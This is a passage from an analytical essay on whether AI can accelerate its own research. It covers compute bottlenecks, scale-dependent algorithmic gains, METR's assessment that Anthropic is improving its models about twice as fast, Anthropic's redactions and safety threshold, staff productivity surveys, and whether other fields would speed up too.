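If the second result is right, research on a fixed stock of chips can't keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. But their data can't show whether the result is right, because they had no figures for research compute at most companies and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second version is meant to study,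 never changes in their data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs used only 10% of the research and development compute and experiments used the other 90%.

Even if compute and labour are complements, the limit on the pace of software progress could be high. Forethought's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, the same formula would allow only a doubling. But stretching the formula this far is risky. A researcher who had fitted the second version in 2012 would have concluded that no increase in computing power could more than double the pace of AI research.

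The elasticity may also change over time. Whitfill has suggested that it could start above 1 and later fall below 1, in which case progress would take off and then fizzle out.

Ho and Whitfill take a more pessimistic starting point in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They put yearly growth, in logarithmic units, at about 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, research effort grows by about 1.15 a year, and the return to research is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. If the number of chips is then held fixed, 1% more AI labour adds only a third of a percent to research effort, so the return to labour alone is about 0.32. That is far below the threshold of 1, even without assuming that labour and compute are complements.

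Ho and Whitfill want companies to run experiments instead of arguing from old data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. If teams with half the chips discovered nearly as much as the others, compute would not be much of a limit. They also propose separating the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, and studying how results change with scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Managers can misjudge this, as developers misjudged their own speed in METR's first trial, but nobody seems to have published even these estimates.

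The main reply to the compute argument is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can drop bad ideas before testing them, stop failing runs early, and test on small models. If a test a thousandth of the size is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. But human researchers already do all this. Whitfill and Wu point out that learning from small tests doesn't change the estimated elasticity if the advantage stays fixed. Better experiments will keep easing the compute limit only if AI keeps improving on people's ability to predict the results of large runs from small ones.

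A company can also buy more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, making labour four times as productive speeds progress up 2.1-fold, but quadrupling the compute as well makes it four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that companies whose researchers get faster therefore have a strong reason to expand their computing power too. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. So experimental compute may hardly be slowing the company down at present, but acceleration that needs ever more chips is not self-sustaining.

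### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the best ideas also look unimpressive in small experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied how much compute each innovation saves in training language models. They estimate that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more as training runs grow. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer. The other was "Chinchilla" scaling, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Chinchilla scaling corrected a mistake that researchers had made in choosing that balance and didn't fix until 2022.

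Algorithmic efficiency measured against an LSTM keeps rising as companies build bigger models, even in a year when nobody discovers anything, while efficiency measured against a recent transformer might not rise at all that year. Much of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore come from steady growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on Gundlach's figures, efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, compared with 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Using the small-scale rate would cut the return to research from 0.83 to 0.37.

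This matters because a software-only loop has to work with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the effect makes an explosion less likely, but thinks it is small given how companies probably measure progress. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the 2026 model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of the larger scale, it should instead train a model with the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 calculations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times.

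Davidson points out that compute only triples between the two measurements, whereas a comparison with an LSTM includes many years of growth. But even in his example, the corrected gain is 24% smaller in logarithms, which are used to calculate the return to research. That is enough to turn a return of 1.2 into 0.91. Companies that measure every few months would have a smaller bias. They would also have the data to calculate it, which Davidson asks them to publish.

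Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. The model is useful for exploring what would happen if compute growth slowed, but it can't be evidence against a software-only explosion, because it rules one out by assumption.

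More recent evidence makes large training runs look less important. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish added that better training methods make a model more capable with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more.

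Gundlach's results stop in 2023, so both accounts could be right about their own periods. If Anthropic has been making better models without much larger training runs, growth in scale can't explain most of its recent gains. That would remove one reason to think algorithmic progress would slow down on fixed hardware. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A final training run can be modest because the laboratory has already used many chips to find out how to do it, so on his account the likely limit is compute for experiments rather than for training.

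Training also takes time. Forethought lists this as a separate obstacle because each new generation of AI could take months to train, however quickly AI researchers think. A laboratory can shorten the wait by training smaller models or improving a model it already has, but both approaches limit which ideas it can use.

### Software is copied, hardware has to be built

A laboratory that finds a better training program can copy it to all its machines the same day. But a better chip design is no use until a factory has made the chips and somebody has installed them in a data centre with enough electricity to run them.

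If a chip takes 24 months to design and another 12 to manufacture and install, using AI to halve the design time cuts the total from 36 months to 24. The chip arrives only 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts with p at two-thirds and s at 2. Even if AI could design the chip instantly, manufacturing and installation would still take 12 months. These are round numbers, but OpenAI's Jalapeño chip had a similar delay, with about 13 months between tape-out and the planned first deployment.

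Chip companies can get round part of this by overlapping projects. If engineers start the next design as soon as they finish the last one, halving the design stage brings out a new chip every 12 months instead of every 24, although each chip still reaches the data centre a year after its design is finished. Overlap helps less with the feedback loop. If designing the next chip requires a better AI system that has to run on the current chip, the engineers must wait for that chip to arrive.

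Better designs are also only one source of growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power it shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful (2 ÷ 1.65), so most of the growth came from making more chips. AI that designs chips can make each one more powerful, but the number made depends mostly on factories, memory suppliers and earlier customer orders.

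Those orders show that the supply of hardware is growing, and AI can help pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which improve AI further. They cite an estimate that the total supply of chips for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This loop is slower than the one through software, and it could run short of electricity or capital. But a company limited by its chips this year may have more of them next year.

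### When the easy gains run out

AI may also speed up research for a while and then use up the improvements it is good at finding. In the case already mentioned, where training needs two processes and AI improves only one of them, Cunningham and colleagues add up the compute costs like this:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose both start at 2, which makes A equal to 1, and AI keeps doubling A₂ but can't improve A₁:

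| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Overall efficiency | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6% |

This is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of time. AI is as good at its part of the job in the last row as in the second, but by the last row its work hardly matters. Someone who saw only the early doublings might mistake what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt for a self-sustaining loop.

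A single process can also have its own limit. For example, if a laboratory's kernels, the small programs that carry out the arithmetic on a chip, already use 50% of the chip's capacity, even perfect kernels could only double the speed. Other parts of training have improved tenfold or more and may still improve much further.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes little time and compute. An agent can rewrite a kernel and quickly test whether the new version is faster, but it may need a long, expensive training run to find out whether a new model architecture is better. Kernels might therefore get close to their maximum possible speed while architectures improve at something closer to the old pace. Training data could also lag behind. Some researchers expect a shortage of good data to limit models, while others argue that most algorithmic progress lets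 a model learn more from the same data, which would ease the shortage.

The best reply is that laboratories move on from a problem once further work on it yields little. When kernels are nearly perfect, people and agents can turn to whatever now uses the most compute, and a more capable AI system may be able to improve things that its predecessors could not. Algorithmic efficiency has grown fairly smoothly for years even though individual ideas ran out, presumably because researchers kept finding new ones. But finding them took ever more staff and compute, so the record doesn't show that efficiency would keep growing smoothly without those increases. Even a temporary burst of progress could be large if several components still have plenty of room for improvement.

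Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team from METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence that none of these limits is about to hold back research at Anthropic, which has been adding chips very quickly. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where a temporary spurt would be most likely to appear.

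## How much faster AI research already moves

Nobody can observe the strength of the feedback loop directly, but an outsider with enough access can check whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to. The most thorough check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and occupied the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Some of the scores were for unreleased models, which METR did not try itself.

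Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Nobody knows how far the gains carry over to open-ended work.

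### Where the factor of two comes from

The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
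|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |

The 95% interval allows only for uncertainty about each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Building an index requires estimating how much harder one benchmark is than another. If the hardest tasks are assumed to be further apart in difficulty, the recent models that solve them appear to have gained more. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the public scores alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

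The newest internal models raised the estimate, and they also make it more likely that the faster progress is a lasting change, because they kept to the steeper trend. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic improved at its usual pace except for one big jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, that might never recur.

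METR has two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading. METR also warned that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, and that Anthropic's models now score nearly perfectly on many of the benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

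### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, then without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

METR reached this conclusion partly by elimination. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which left hiring, other changes in how the company works, and AI. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and a smaller one by October 2026.

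The interviews did not settle how large AI's share was. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. They described "signs of life" in autonomous research, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. So most of the 80% consists of AI helping people rather than replacing them.

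Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The public therefore has METR's considered judgement without the reasons for it. The people who made that judgement saw more than anyone else outside Anthropic, but METR called it substantially uncertain.

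Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration, because faster researchers also gave Anthropic a reason to expand the computing power it uses for experiments (research compute). METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but research compute is a separate input. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which doubling both labour and research compute relative to the old trend doubles progress. Labour accounts for 55% of that gain, measured in logarithms. Some of the extra labour comes from hiring, which lowers AI's share further.

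This is partly a disagreement about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. But a company that couldn't get the chips would have sped up much less with the same AI.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that it had seen such evidence and whether its findings depended on it. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

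Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is believable, since a list of which methods worked best would be valuable to any competitor, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything.

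The redacted evidence may not be decisive either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

Bot Mutiny lists other problems with the process. Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

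On the other side, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR had also published the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The team's conclusion deserves more trust because the private data changed their minds instead of confirming what they already thought.

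### Anthropic's threshold

The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold there. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

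The public version of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, said that AI had sped up the company's research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly already be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

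METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so what the public learned depended more on the choice of words than on the evidence.

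In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's reading of METR's assessment, published a few days later, was that Anthropic already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because expecting a doubled pace is enough to meet the threshold.

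Anthropic and METR could disagree about whether Anthropic has observed a doubling in pace, even if they agree on the data, because they use different baselines. METR uses the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much. METR thinks Anthropic may have had a slow stretch during METR's baseline period. If so, Anthropic's pace could reach twice METR's baseline without reaching twice the policy's.

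### What the companies measure themselves

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own evidence. Anthropic's article from June 2026 includes several measures besides the growth in code per engineer.

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results are strong evidence of progress on one kind of research work, in which the goal is fixed and a program can score every attempt quickly. They don't mean that Anthropic's own training runs became 52 times as fast, because experts have already spent years optimising the code for those runs.

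In another test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a whole research project on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one that each group closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

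Choosing what to do next is the part of research that people still do best. To test how well models do this, Anthropic reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

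Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a poor decision, so even an average colleague might have won most of the comparisons. These percentages therefore don't show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. People would have looked better if Anthropic had chosen moments when the person corrected the model's mistake. Anthropic acknowledges this and treats the human choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models. The improvement between models is more informative, but it amounts to about 17 of the 129 moments. The judge may also favour proposals that resemble its own.

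A general index of AI capability could also miss some of a model's progress at research, which matters most for the feedback loop. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's August report described an internal system called Model 2 that the company had no plans to release. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on one such index, AECI, or about a month of progress. It also reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5.

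In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reproduces a chart in which every category of research activity at OpenAI had grown since the start of the year.

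Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Most of the evidence also concerns how much computing OpenAI uses to run AI, such as the hundredfold rise in the share of research compute that goes to internal coding. OpenAI expressed some of its agents' work in workdays, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent works for three days on an idea that fails, a count like this still rises by three days, even though the work adds nothing to research.

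Companies raising money have an obvious motive to exaggerate, but that motive probably doesn't fully explain their claims. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown at the same time as the company's announcement.

### Why staff surveys run high

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI, on projects they would have taken on anyway. By October, in informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

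Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower than fourfold, and METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence. People voted in those polls by adding an emoji to a message. Their colleagues can see the votes, and heavy AI use is normal in their office. The earlier survey at least specified which projects to consider, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

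An earlier survey of Anthropic's staff had worse problems. Anthropic cited it in its February risk report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests of the model.

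Someone who answers such a survey honestly can still be wrong. A programmer has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, and METR's first trial showed that people do this badly. They can also remember a job that took an hour instead of a week and forget the afternoons when AI didn't help. Even a correct answer would describe only that person's own work, which may then wait for a training run or for someone else's decision.

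An experiment can avoid these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, or gives a finished model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

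Both groups used AI, so the result measures the gain from one model to a later one, not the gain from AI as a whole. This comparison is useful for judging the loop, which depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research. It also avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI, since no one is asked to. But the study was a small pilot with a single task, speeding up a program, which is the kind of work recent models do best.

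### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger gain for the people doing the research. She reasons in three steps.

The first step separates progress due to better algorithms from progress due to more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If they used to provide two-thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they provided half, three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

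Next she separates labour from compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour has sped up, then labour must have sped up by the square of the gain in algorithms. A gain of 2 to 3 times would therefore mean that labour has sped up 4 to 9 times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months at that pace, AI would have to speed up labour roughly tenfold. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten researchers because a team has to divide and coordinate its work.

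If AI has already done this much and each improvement speeds up the next, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, but she considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

Her reasoning is careful, but each step magnifies any error in her starting figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, then by her method algorithms would have to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as before, and labour would have to speed up by only 2.6 to 3.2 times, before adjusting for harder ideas. That labour speedup is close to Kwa's estimate of how much coding agents had sped up Anthropic's researchers by mid-2026.

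The second step also assumes that research compute stayed on its old trend. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic expanded it faster, some of the gain came from compute rather than labour. Cotra notes that her figure of 10 agrees surprisingly well with the staff's estimate of 12. The agreement is weak evidence, because her figure could be several times too high or too low and the staff poll is even less reliable.

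The extrapolation rests on a single change of pace. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice its old level, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again every year, they will bring 28 years of progress (4 + 8 + 16). The estimate of 1.9 can't show which will happen, because it compares only one period before October 2025 with one after it. METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck lies ahead favours further acceleration, but it covers only the next year, and experts may not see an obstacle until they reach it.

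### What a doubled pace leaves open

METR's estimate can't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's outside inputs were still growing. The company was hiring throughout the period METR studied and spending several times as much on computing as a year before.

Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56 is well below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration, but a loop of that strength would still multiply progress by about 2.3 in the long run. METR's estimate is therefore roughly what we would expect from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation if the loop is still below the threshold. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubled pace as it accelerated.

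A total can also grow faster for a while when a fast-growing part of it overtakes a slow-growing one. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), for example, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

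Research labour could behave the same way. Suppose people do 95% of a company's research and AI does 5%, and each year the human part grows by half while AI's part grows fivefold. Total research grows 1.7-fold in the first year, 2.0-fold in the second and 2.8-fold in the third, although neither part's growth rate has changed. Total growth then levels off at fivefold a year, and continues only while the company keeps adding chips to run the AI.

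To tell these cases apart, someone would have to track the pace of progress over several more generations of models and subtract the effect of new staff and chips. Anthropic has most of the data for this, but it redacted much of what it showed METR about algorithmic progress.

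## Whether other research would speed up too

METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covers tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Much of the work of improving an AI model is like this, but much of drug or battery development is not. AI companies could therefore improve AI much faster while other research continued at its old pace.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

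Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a *narrow* capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from a *broad* one, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capability is part of the feedback loop. For example, a model that writes better training code speeds up work on its successor even if it can't help a hospital treat patients.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. The effect on everyone else depends on how much each doubling is worth to them:

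| Year | Doublings of efficiency | Growth elsewhere if every doubling adds 10% | Growth elsewhere if each doubling adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 21% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 46% | 2.4% |

In the last column, AI research ends up four times as fast as it started, while growth elsewhere falls by three-quarters. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if bigger models and better algorithms were enough for AI to beat people at optimising code, but AI lacked the data to do the same in other practical fields.

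They call the clean split a strong simplification. Much of mathematics and programming is easy to check, so even a narrow acceleration would have effects outside AI companies. A company with very fast AI research could also use it to work around the missing data, for example by finding ways to learn more from fewer laboratory experiments, though somebody would still have to run those experiments.

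### Does cheap checking decide where AI advances first?

Easy checking helps AI in two ways. Chan and colleagues explain that during training, a model can learn from which of its own attempts at a problem succeed, so it needs fewer examples from people. In use, an agent can try many approaches and keep one that works. If these advantages matter most, AI should advance first wherever a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right.

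Mathematics is a good example. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced a computer-checkable version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a 1637 statement about whole numbers. The original proof is 129 pages long and took people months to verify, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). AI also helps with new results. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* lists three long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI-assisted systems helped solve within a year.

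The same method works on software. In formal verification, people specify a property that a program should have, then prove that the program always has it. Galois, which works on such methods, describes constructing the proof as the hardest and slowest part, and AI can now do it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years.

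People still have to choose the property to prove. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that the library does what its users want. In *lf-lean*, Theorem Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, describes a way to reduce this work. People write one general specification for a whole class of tasks, and a computer checks every result against it. Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification on a translation between two proof languages.

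Drug development is very different. Doctors have to wait months to see whether a drug slows lung scarring, for example, and a faster computer doesn't shorten the wait. On 9 September 2026, the company Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with the help of AI. A Phase 3 trial is usually the last large test before a company applies for approval. The company's report, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, says the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

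These cases support the idea that it matters how hard results are to check, but they differ in other ways too, since a trial involves patients and regulators and a proof is only text. AI has also succeeded where checking is hard. Language models wrote fluent essays years before they could prove hard theorems, although no program can reliably check an essay. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded even though confirming one shape in a laboratory can take years. Both had plenty of data to learn from, and AlphaFold's came from decades of laboratory measurements. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) lists three conditions under which AI excels: too many possibilities to search one by one, a clear objective, and enough data or a way to simulate it. The data can come from easy checking or from a large stock of past results.

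Oettl also divides drug research into three successive choices: a disease target, a way of acting on it, and a candidate from roughly 10^60 drug-like molecules. AI is currently best at the last. A faster search for candidates lets trials start sooner but doesn't shorten them. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval all take time.

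But AI could make each trial more likely to succeed. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval, and choosing better targets raises this to two in ten. The same number of trials would then produce twice as many approved drugs, though each would still take as long.

### Jones's slowest-task argument

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can do enormous calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks weak links. He thinks that AI may well accelerate growth, but that the large gains will come only after machines take over the vast majority of these tasks.

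His argument is a broader version of Amdahl's law that allows for some substitution between tasks. If AI makes an unlimited amount of some tasks available for free, output becomes

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times as large. Here s is the share of spending that used to go on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones takes to be well below 1.

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
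|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), so unlimited free software would add little in any column. The same article reports Jones's estimate that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. This matches the formula with an elasticity of 0.2. Korinek, Jones and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which would make GDP double. They note that published estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above 1. So Jones is right that slow tasks hold growth back, but the size of the effect is unknown.

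In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. Most of that growth therefore depended on machines taking over new tasks, not just getting better at old ones. But they measured which tasks businesses had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

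They then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite in the model around 2060. The result therefore depends heavily on which past pattern AI follows.

### Linked fields and reinvested output

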